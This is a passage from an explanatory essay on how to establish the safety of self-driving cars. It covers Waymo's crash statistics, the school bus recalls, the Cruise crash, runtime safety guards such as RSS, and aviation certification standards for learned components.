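| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
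| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include any in which a human driver rear-ended a taxi, and better driving by the taxi can prevent only some of those.

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for three serious crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 79% to 85%. These intervals account only for random variation, not for mistakes in the comparison.

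The comparison group is all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo took their crashes from police records, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also raised the injury crash figure for human drivers to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo did not correct the figures for serious injuries and airbags in this way.

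Small gaps in the data matter more because there were only three serious crashes. Waymo uses the police report to determine whether a crash was serious, and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three of the crashes with unknown severity were serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to about 90%.

Empty taxis do not explain much of Waymo's lower injury rate. Its taxis often drive without passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure, but crashes in which an airbag opened fell by the same 82%, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the taxi. Newer cars do not explain much of the difference either. In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance (summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability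 Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026)).

Waymo has an interest in these results, its own researchers designed the comparison, and it collaborated with the reinsurer Swiss Re on the insurance study. But Waymo published its methods in peer-reviewed papers and lets anyone download the data, and federal rules require it to report the crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) checks part of the result without using Waymo's mileage. It compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report driverless crashes, and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. That method can't show whether the total number of crashes per mile is lower.

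### Limits of the crash record

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Even if none of its three serious crashes was fatal, 271.3 million miles would be enough to show only that its death rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, a limit slightly above the national rate. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and counts deaths per mile driven by everyone, whereas Waymo's crash rates count every vehicle involved in a crash. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so mixing the two kinds of rate can make a taxi fleet look much worse than it is.

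Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how well the simulation predicts what the other driver would have done.

Waymo's record combines many software releases, and the company argues that splitting it would leave too little data for each. In its four older cities, the fleet drove about 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a release would need about four weeks without a serious crash to show that it was better than human drivers. It would need about 19 months without a death to pass the 294-million-mile test, and Waymo replaces its software much more often than that.

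However, the overall results have been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an earlier Waymo study that found an 80% reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% after 271.3 million. Waymo's development process seems to have kept producing good releases, although this doesn't guarantee that the next one will be.

The taxis drive only where and when Waymo allows them to. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) recorded a recall because taxis on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Waymo updated its maps and restricted driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix. In June, Waymo decided on another recall because its taxis could enter closed construction zones on freeways at speed, and NHTSA noted that Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the meantime. These precautions were sensible, but human drivers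 kept driving in those conditions. The surface-street record therefore reflects both the software and Waymo's decisions about when to use it.

The confidence intervals treat crashes as independent, but every taxi in a fleet can run the same software and share its faults. Suppose a rare kind of dust storm reaches one of the cities every five years and causes 50 serious crashes in an afternoon. The count of three serious crashes would be correct until that afternoon, then rise to 53, almost as many as the 58 expected of human drivers. Evidence about a fault like this depends on how many dust storms the fleet has driven through, so another 100 million miles in good weather would add almost none.

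### Stopped school buses

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. In some cases, a taxi running this software stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software had formed the belief that the taxi was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

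According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the rule against blocking priority vehicles was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. It became dangerous only when the new predictions indicated more often that a taxi was in the way. Waymo did not say whether the prediction method was a trained network or a set of written rules.

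The first known case of a Waymo taxi wrongly driving past a school bus was on 22 September. By mid-November, Waymo had received 12 citations for this behaviour, and all 3,067 of its driverless vehicles were affected. Waymo updated them between 5 and 17 November to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. A taxi could still form the false belief, but it would no longer drive past the bus because of it.

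None of these incidents led to a collision, so they did not affect the crash statistics. A fleet could have an excellent injury record while making an error that would eventually kill a child. To measure how often this error happens, engineers would have to count encounters with stopped school buses instead of miles. To show that a taxi passes a stopped bus less than once in 1,000 encounters, they would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation.

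In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software update was an adequate fix for school bus safety violations. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

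The update may have reduced incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and NHTSA opened its inquiry about 50 weeks after that. If there were ten incidents before the update and eleven after it, for example, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 80%. NHTSA has not published the counts needed to tell whether the rate fell.

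At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped.

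### Is a good record a good enough reason?

Philosophers disagree about whether a track record can justify trust in a process that nobody can follow. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that it can. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that a person can be justified in believing a computation's result without being able to trace the steps, if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true results in the relevant contexts.

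In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) explain that the theory still requires people to give reasons for thinking the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, tests of whether small changes alter the result, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Most of this evidence comes from outside the system, so even an opaque network can qualify as reliable.

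Critics want reasons that people can inspect. Alvarado, whom Schmidt and Blatt cite, argues that users need some information about how a system works to understand where its errors could come from. Rushby's *Computer Science meets Philosophy* sets a stricter standard, requiring that nobody can think of new information that would overturn a safety argument. In his example, a woman looks at a clock at two o'clock and correctly believes that it is two, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true by luck, and learning that the clock had stopped would remove her reason for holding it.

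A reliabilist would also reject the stopped clock, because it is wrong for most of the day. A harder case is a system that has been right hundreds of thousands of times under conditions that are about to change.

### Moving to a new city

Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon start driving without a human behind the wheel in Denver, where it snows in winter. The five cities in its record get hardly any snow. Should people in Denver trust the taxis because of that record?

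A reliabilist can point to Waymo's previous moves to new cities. Its rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. In Atlanta, Waymo had 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 8.6 million miles. It also had no serious crashes there, but this is weaker evidence because a fleet that drove like the average person would have had a 15% chance of the same result.

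But whether the process is reliable in Denver depends on how one describes it. It has a long and good record if it is described as "driving in American cities", but almost none if it is described as "driving on snow". Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and crash statistics alone can't solve it. Someone has to decide which differences between cities matter, which requires some knowledge of what the system relies on. A system that finds its lane mostly from painted lines could lose it when snow covers them. Snow on the ground may matter less to a system that uses lidar and a detailed map, though falling snow could disturb the lidar. A trained network may also fail on unfamiliar input without any drop in its reported confidence.

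Supporters of inspection would therefore look for facts that could defeat the argument for Denver, such as snow. But inspection can fail too. People could read the rules in Uber's test car, yet nobody corrected the one that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions until after the crash. And if Waymo's estimate of 841 avoided injury crashes is even roughly right, refusing to use any system that people can't fully inspect would lead to more injury crashes.

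Driving in Denver with a human ready to take over would provide new evidence, and a Bayesian calculation shows how much. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the taxis will be as safe there as elsewhere, with about 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, and that if they are wrong the rate will be one per million, about five times the human average. After 3 million miles without a serious crash, the probability that they are wrong falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If being wrong instead means that the taxis crash as often as the average human driver, the same miles lower it only to about 6%. So a short local trial can make a very high crash rate unlikely without showing that the taxis have kept most of their safety advantage, and a trial in summer provides no evidence about driving in snow.

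Schmidt and Blatt argue that the required reliability should rise with the harm an error could do. Because most people can't assess a system's reliability themselves, they propose that independent certifiers do it, using test results and a "construction model". This model describes the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. A certifier wouldn't need to understand every weight in the network to notice that the tests didn't include snow.

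They also argue that reliability is a property of the whole process, including the people who use the computer's results. In the Austin incident, the taxi stopped and sent the right question to the remote assistant, but the assistant had a false belief about the bus. Measuring the software alone would have missed this failure.

### What also applies to written rules

The rule of 3 divided by the failure rate applies to any machine, whether people wrote its rules or a network learned them. A rule-defined car would have to drive the same 294 million miles without a death if its developers relied on its driving record alone. A fleet of rule-defined taxis would also share faults, since every taxi would use the same rules.

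Rushby divides the argument for an autonomous car into two questions, whether its model of the world is accurate and whether its actions are safe given that model. He thinks engineers can often verify the actions by conventional methods, but suspects that they can establish the model's accuracy only by accumulating miles of driving. Written rules don't remove this need. An engineer can prove that a tracker confirms an object after three detections in five frames, but must measure how often the detector finds a pedestrian in the rain. One of the most serious flaws in TCAS II emerged in service, even though the system had clear rules and a cooperative environment.

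The wide range of real situations is a problem for both rule-defined and learned systems. In one fairly small dataset that Rushby cites, 26 scenarios account for half of all pedestrian accidents, and another 5,287 scenarios account for the other half. People who write rules can miss one of these scenarios as easily as people who collect training data. Reviewing the code may not reveal the gap, so an expert who is 90% confident that an aircraft's control software has no faults should be much less confident about a rule-defined car on an open road.

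Written rules make it easier to reuse old evidence after a change. If an engineer edits the rule for school buses and can prove that no other decision depends on it, the existing evidence from motorways still applies. Retraining a network can change its response to any input, so engineers have to retest much more widely. The advantage of written rules depends on keeping the parts of the software separate. In the August release, an old rule about priority vehicles became dangerous because a different part had started to supply it with different beliefs.

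## Combining written rules with learned components

Engineers can use a trained planner without proving anything about it if they add a separate guard, a simpler component that monitors the planner and overrides it when a safety condition is about to fail. If they prove that the guard keeps the car safe whatever the planner proposes, the proof still holds after they retrain the planner.

### How a guard works

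In a car, each cycle might run as follows:

1. The trained planner proposes an action, such as a path or a change of speed.
2. The guard calculates every state that the car and its surroundings could be in before the next check if the car takes this action.
3. If a fallback, usually braking, could still prevent a collision from all of those states, the guard lets the action through.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and keeps control until the guard finds the planner's proposals acceptable again.

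The switching condition can be written in one line. Let S be the set of states from which engineers have proved that the fallback prevents a collision. In state s, the guard accepts action a only if

Reach(s, a, Δt) ⊆ S

where Reach(s, a, Δt) contains every state that is possible during the time Δt until the next check. If the car starts in S, it stays there as long as the guard accepts the planner's actions. When the guard rejects one, the fallback takes over from a state in which it is known to work.

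The guard has to look ahead because the car keeps moving until the next check. The control envelope of Teuber and colleagues also allows for this movement, but they prove before the drive that a network always stays inside it. A guard checks each decision as the network makes it, so the size of the network doesn't matter, but the guard has to interrupt whenever the network gets a decision wrong. If the planner regained control as soon as the condition held again, the car might switch between braking and accelerating several times a second, so engineers can require a larger margin for handing control back than for taking it.

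### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known safety condition for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns five rules of ordinary driving into formulas. Under these rules, a driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, and should take care where visibility is limited and avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another.

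For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car never brakes harder than b_max. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

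Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must start braking within half a second and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. This is the "proper response" in RSS. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and the formula guarantees that the rear car then has enough room for the proper response. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument covers the next time it becomes unsafe. In traffic, the car works out its response to each other vehicle separately and follows the strictest one.

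*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes RSS as a control envelope, because a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. A trained planner can therefore drive the car while RSS serves as the guard's condition. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out that a proper response can be harsh, which reduces comfort and uses more fuel, so a good planner would normally keep a larger gap.

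The safe distance depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 29.4 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 34.4 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 44.4 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 3.5 m/s² | 48.3 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 54.4 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the assumption in the last row because it would make normal traffic impossible, and they want regulators to settle the values. But a car that runs into a stationary lorry stops almost instantly. If that happened to the front car in the example, a rear car at the "safe" distance of 29.35 metres could hit it at up to 16 metres per second (57 km/h). RSS allows this risk because its aim is that the car never causes an accident. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the proofs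 also depend on other road users keeping to constraints.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, combines learned and rule-based driving software. NVIDIA describes its software as a trained end-to-end model that does the main driving, alongside a "parallel classical safety stack", a second complete set of driving software that adds redundancy and keeps the car within defined safety limits. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the redundancy extends across sensing, planning and execution. The driver must still supervise the car as a further safeguard. La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that the system was on sale in China and North America by October 2026, and that Mercedes planned to bring it to Stuttgart and Munich by the end of the year.

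NVIDIA and Mercedes want to use the same design without a driver. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* (Soares) describes a planned robotaxi with both stacks, plus cameras, radar and lidar. The two companies extended their partnership in October 2026, and its goals include automated luxury-car services (Nordqvist, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*). *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* (Potter) reports that none of NVIDIA's European robotaxi, van and truck projects was in full commercial service that month.

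These descriptions leave out most of what an engineer would need to judge the design. NVIDIA does not say what triggers a switch between the stacks, what the fallback manoeuvres are, or how often the classical stack overrides the trained one. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the software. This component may choose between the stacks, but its name is not enough to confirm that. NVIDIA also does not say whether the classical stack uses trained networks to detect pedestrians. If it does, and they resemble the networks in the trained stack, both stacks could miss the same person.

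The CLA was the best performer of 2025 in crash and safety tests by Euro NCAP, an independent European body. Those tests cover functions such as emergency braking, but a good result does not show whether a car's two stacks fail together in rare situations.

### A guard needs beliefs too

The RSS formula needs a distance and two speeds, which a car has to get from its sensors. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that a guard alone can make a self-driving car safe. They divide a system's model of the world into a local model of what is around the car now and a domain model of how those things move. People can write the guard's domain model and check it thoroughly. But if the guard gets its local model from a trained network, the proof depends on an input that nobody has shown to be correct.

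If the network misses a pedestrian, for example, the guard has no distance to check. If the network misclassifies her as a litter bin, the guard predicts that she won't move and approves the planner's decision to maintain speed. The proof about the guard is correct in both cases.

Not every machine has this problem. An unmanned aircraft that has to stay inside a permitted area can use conventional navigation to find its position and conventional guidance to turn back at the boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system "assuredly guarded" because its guard uses no machine learning for perception or action.

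They compare eight designs, which differ mainly in where the guard gets its beliefs. The table groups the most important ones.

| Design | Source of the guard's beliefs | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained system alone | No guard | No |
| Guard on actions | Same trained perception as the planner | No |
| Guard on actions | Its own, different trained perception | No |
| Guard on actions | One model built by several different trained systems | Weakly |
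| Conventional backup guard | Conventional sensing | Yes, if it covers the hazards and its interventions are acceptable |

The condition in the last row is hard to meet on a road. Automatic emergency braking is the obvious candidate for the backup, but braking for an obstacle ahead deals with only some kinds of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. A guard that brakes for more kinds of hazard without better perception will also brake more often when there is no hazard.

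### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

False beliefs can also make a fallback dangerous. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise, the taxi's operator, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause and published a redacted version of its analysis (Cruise, 2024).

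The taxi was following a rule to make an emergency stop after a collision classified as serious, and to pull over after a less serious one so as not to block traffic. The pedestrian had been in front of the taxi, but the software classified the collision as a side impact, which counted as less serious, so the taxi pulled over.

The software had inferred the point of impact from the last positions it had tracked. Just before the impact, the woman was so close that the taxi's body hid most of her from the relevant lidars, which could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane. A second false belief came from the map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but because of the map error it rejected its position as a stopping place.

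The harm came from the system's false beliefs about where the pedestrian was and where the lane ended. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Better recognition of the pedestrian would not have changed the response, because the rule treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

A much simpler check, which compared wheel speeds and required no belief about pedestrians, eventually stopped the taxi. Her body resisted the taxi's movement, so the left rear wheel began to turn at a different speed from the others. About four seconds after the taxi had set off, this difference put the software into a degraded state that ends in a stop. The check worked too late to prevent the injury that triggered it, but Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

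Engineers call a stop at the roadside a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the risk need not be minimal, and argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including under the car. This changes what the rule requires the car to believe. A rule that let the taxi move unless it believed someone was in the way would have let it move, because it was no longer tracking the pedestrian. A rule that let it move only after confirming that nobody was underneath would have kept it still.

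Under the stricter rule, a taxi that can't see under itself would block the road after every minor bump until a person checked it. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed designers to get taxis moving again quickly. He recommends a short wait for remote staff. In this case they connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and reported that it had updated the software.

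The crash also shows a gap in guards that check each road user separately. About two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the taxi had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either path would cross its own. RSS also compares the autonomous car with one other road user at a time, so a guard based on it would probably have missed the coming collision in the next lane too.

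### Diverse sensors, layers and narrow conditions

Bloomfield and Rushby keep the guard but look for ways to rely less on any one trained network. The first is to give the guard different sensors or perception software from the planner's. The guard's perception can also be simpler. A planner must determine whether an object is a cyclist and where she is looking so that it can predict her path. A guard could detect only that something is there and keep the car out of a large box around it.

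When two systems hold different beliefs, many of their disagreements will be false alarms. Merging their beliefs can also cause errors, as the changing classifications in the Uber crash showed. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore favour a single model that predicts what each sensor should detect next and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong. If a vehicle that the car has followed for some time suddenly disappears, the large prediction error triggers a slower process that looks for an explanation, such as another vehicle hiding it. A taxi designed this way might have kept the San Francisco pedestrian in its model after it lost track of her.

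Another remedy is to add layers. A nuclear power station typically has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that corrects operation when the plant nears a limit, and a shutdown system. Engineers prove only the shutdown system to the highest standard. Shutdowns are expensive, and the limitation system makes them less frequent.

A car could have a trained planner, a safety layer with its own trained perception, and a conventional emergency brake. Suppose the planner classifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake can't distinguish a box from a boulder, so it would stop the car abruptly at the last moment. The safety layer can't identify the object either, but it detects the object earlier and can change lanes. If the emergency brake alone would intervene every 500 miles and the safety layer handles 98% of those cases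 first, the car makes an emergency stop every 25,000 miles. The safety layer can do this without a proof because the safety argument depends on the brake.

Engineers can also narrow the conditions in which each guard has to work. In slow traffic, forward radar and emergency braking may be enough. On a motorway, a guard needs to look further ahead, and could do so using cameras with hand-written image processing, and could slow the car early. Bloomfield and Rushby call such narrow sets of conditions micro-ODDs, after the operational design domain, and propose several backup guards with a detector that selects the right one. The detector must form a correct belief about which conditions the car is in, though telling a motorway from a traffic jam is much easier than finding every pedestrian. Engineers can sometimes change the surroundings instead. A driverless shuttle with its own fenced track,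 like many driverless trains, doesn't need to recognise other traffic.

### Whether the layers fail together

Diversity is most valuable if the different systems fail independently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who aim for one death per billion hours of driving, rely on this independence. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to check the sensing, provided that at least two independent subsystems detect each object.

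A rough calculation shows where such a figure can come from. If two subsystems each fail dangerously in one hour out of 32,000, and do so independently, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. To confirm the rate for each subsystem, engineers need about 95,000 hours without a failure, which is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate.

If 1% of each subsystem's failures come from conditions that make both fail, such as heavy spray from a lorry, then both fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times the target rate. Engineers would almost certainly not detect this from the 95,000 hours of data, which would contain only about three failures of each subsystem even at the assumed rate. Measuring the joint rate directly would take about 3 billion hours of testing, which the second subsystem was meant to make unnecessary.

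Bloomfield and Rushby accept that different systems together are usually more reliable than one. But they see no feasible way to confirm that the systems fail independently, and no strong reason to believe they do, because some situations are hard for every system. They ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels. Engineers can gain modest confidence in independence and look for signs that it is absent, for example by counting how often both subsystems misjudge the same scene. The more cautious designs therefore use diversity to reduce emergency stops and don't multiply the subsystems' failure rates to estimate the combined rate.

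### Networks that feed logical rules

Engineers can apply written rules to a network's beliefs instead of a car's actions. Systems that pass a network's outputs to explicit logic are called neurosymbolic. In *ROAD-R* (2023), Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues wrote 243 logical requirements for the labels in videos of road scenes, such as that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. Six existing networks broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions. The researchers added a final step that corrects the labels so that they are guaranteed to satisfy every requirement. Using the requirements also improved accuracy.

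Suppose a network gives "red" a score of 0.6 and "green" a score of 0.55, and accepts any label above 0.5. The resulting belief is that the light is both red and green. The smallest correction drops "green". If the light really is green, the car now has a consistent but false belief, much as Rakow's toy car could satisfy its knowledge base and still be wrong about every oncoming car. Rules of this kind can correct an error only when it produces a contradiction.

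Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about symbolic AI in general. A program can draw valid conclusions from its premises, but the conclusions are reliable only if the premises are. They also note that the rules in 1980s expert systems were often reasonable individually but inconsistent or incomplete together. Adding a neural network to a rule-based system doesn't remove either problem.

### Rules that learned systems write

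Training can also produce the rules. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained a network to play a simplified version of the video game Pong, then trained a decision tree to copy it. The tree was a series of yes-or-no questions about the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. While the tree played, they recorded the action the network would have taken in each situation. They trained the tree on these actions, giving more weight to situations where a mistake would do more harm.

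The resulting tree had only 31 nodes. A verifier found a starting position from which the tree would lose. The researchers traced the loss to one bad decision, added a node to correct it, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. As with the automata that Carr and colleagues extracted, the proof covers the tree and not the network, so the machine has to run the tree instead of the network. The tree also receives the ball's position as a number, so this work does not solve the problem of perception.

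Language models now write whole programs along with proofs that the code meets an engineer's specification. A proof checker rejects any faulty proof, so nobody has to trust or understand the model. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave general-purpose models thousands of specifications in three languages. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% of those in Verus, which checks programs in Rust, and 27% of those in Lean. On an older test in which models only had to complete proofs in Dafny, the best result had already risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

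In early 2026, Kim Morrison, who works on the Lean proof assistant, used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used program for compressing data. The new version comes with a machine-checked proof that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. That specification fits on one line and is obviously what a user wants.

The specification for a guard is harder to get right. As with the cruise-control agent's distance formula, an engineer could leave out the response time and still get a valid proof. In the RSS example, the calculated safe distance would then be 15 metres instead of 29.35. Someone who knows how cars brake has a good chance of noticing the omission, because the specification is short. The network that measures the gap has no comparable specification to review, because nobody can define in pixels what counts as a car 29 metres ahead.

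## What safety standards and regulators accept

Before a manufacturer can sell an airliner, an aviation authority must accept the evidence that the airliner's software is safe. The established way of presenting this evidence suits software that people write from stated requirements.

### From requirement to code to test

The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard for aircraft software published in Europe as ED-12C. Engineers break down the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for each system, and then for its software. They link each software requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow these links in either direction, for example from a line of code back to the reason for it.

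A simplified version of the TCAS II alert shows how this works. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the system should issue a resolution advisory if the other aircraft meets the altitude test and is also less than 25 seconds or less than 0.55 nautical miles away. A programmer could write this as

advisory = (tau < 25 or distance < 0.55) and altitude_test

Engineers derive tests from the requirement, then measure how much of the code those tests have exercised. At the strictest level, they must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough here:

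| Test | tau < 25 | distance < 0.55 | Altitude test | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Met | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Met | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Met | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Not met | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in tau, tests 2 and 3 only in distance, and tests 1 and 4 only in altitude. If the programmer had forgotten the distance limit, test 3 would fail. If the programmer had added a rule that no requirement mentions, the tests would probably not exercise all of it. The engineers would then have to justify the extra rule with a requirement or delete it.

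### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A trained network can have a clear requirement, such as "report every aircraft within three nautical miles", but engineers can't break it down into smaller requirements that match particular weights. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) notes that people can't interpret the weights, which limits direct links between the requirements and the implementation. If the network misses gliders, engineers can't find a line of code that should have detected them.

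Measuring coverage doesn't help much either. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test can be enough for 100% coverage. The small network that slows a drifting car, described earlier, calculates y = 2h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ responds to drifting right and h₂ to drifting left. A test with the car one metre to the right runs every line of code and correctly slows the car by 2 metres per second. If training had set the second weight to 0.2 instead of 2, the same test would still pass with every line covered, but the car would slow by only 0.2 metres per second when it drifted a metre to the left. An engineer would find this fault by testing one input on each side. Nobody has a similarly short list of test inputs for a network that reads camera images.

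The program that multiplies the inputs by the weights is ordinary code that engineers can trace and test in the usual way. They also have to check that the network behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as on the machines that trained it. These checks don't show that the weights produce true beliefs. FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on the agency's machine-learning work, therefore states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

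### Aviation

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 sets out "learning assurance" as a substitute for tracing each belief to a written rule, which a reviewer can't do with a learned network. Developers describe in detail the conditions in which the network will work, show that their data represent those conditions, document the training, and test the result on separate data. The reviewer can then trace the network to the images and training run that produced it.

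EASA also wants developers to put a number on how well the network generalises, meaning how much worse it might do on new inputs. One simple formula for a finished network is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent test images and 1 − δ is the confidence. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. A camera that takes ten images a second could therefore produce about 440 more errors an hour than the test suggested. If the network made no errors at all in the test, a tighter formula would still allow about 11 an hour. Both figures assume that the new images come from the same conditions as the test images. This is useful evidence about average accuracy, but far from enough for a function whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

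For this reason, EASA limits where it will accept trained components at first. The limits depend on the development assurance level, which reflects the harm a failure could do:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What tests must exercise under DO-178C | Learned components EASA will accept at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition's separate effect | None |
| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of every decision | None |
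| C | Major | Every statement | Supervised learning |
| D | Minor | No coverage target | Supervised and unsupervised learning |

Developers normally build TCAS II to level B, so a neural network that took over its decisions would be unacceptable for now, even if engineers had proved as much about it as Bak and Tran proved about the faster aircraft in their study.

EASA expects that developers won't always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough. When they can't, they can monitor the network's output and switch to a traditional backup, much like the guards described earlier. The concept paper also reports that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, in which a program reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. This is some evidence for Rakow's remark about the continuing role of rules, although learning still dominates the applications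 EASA receives.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet responded to them in September and that a second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present.

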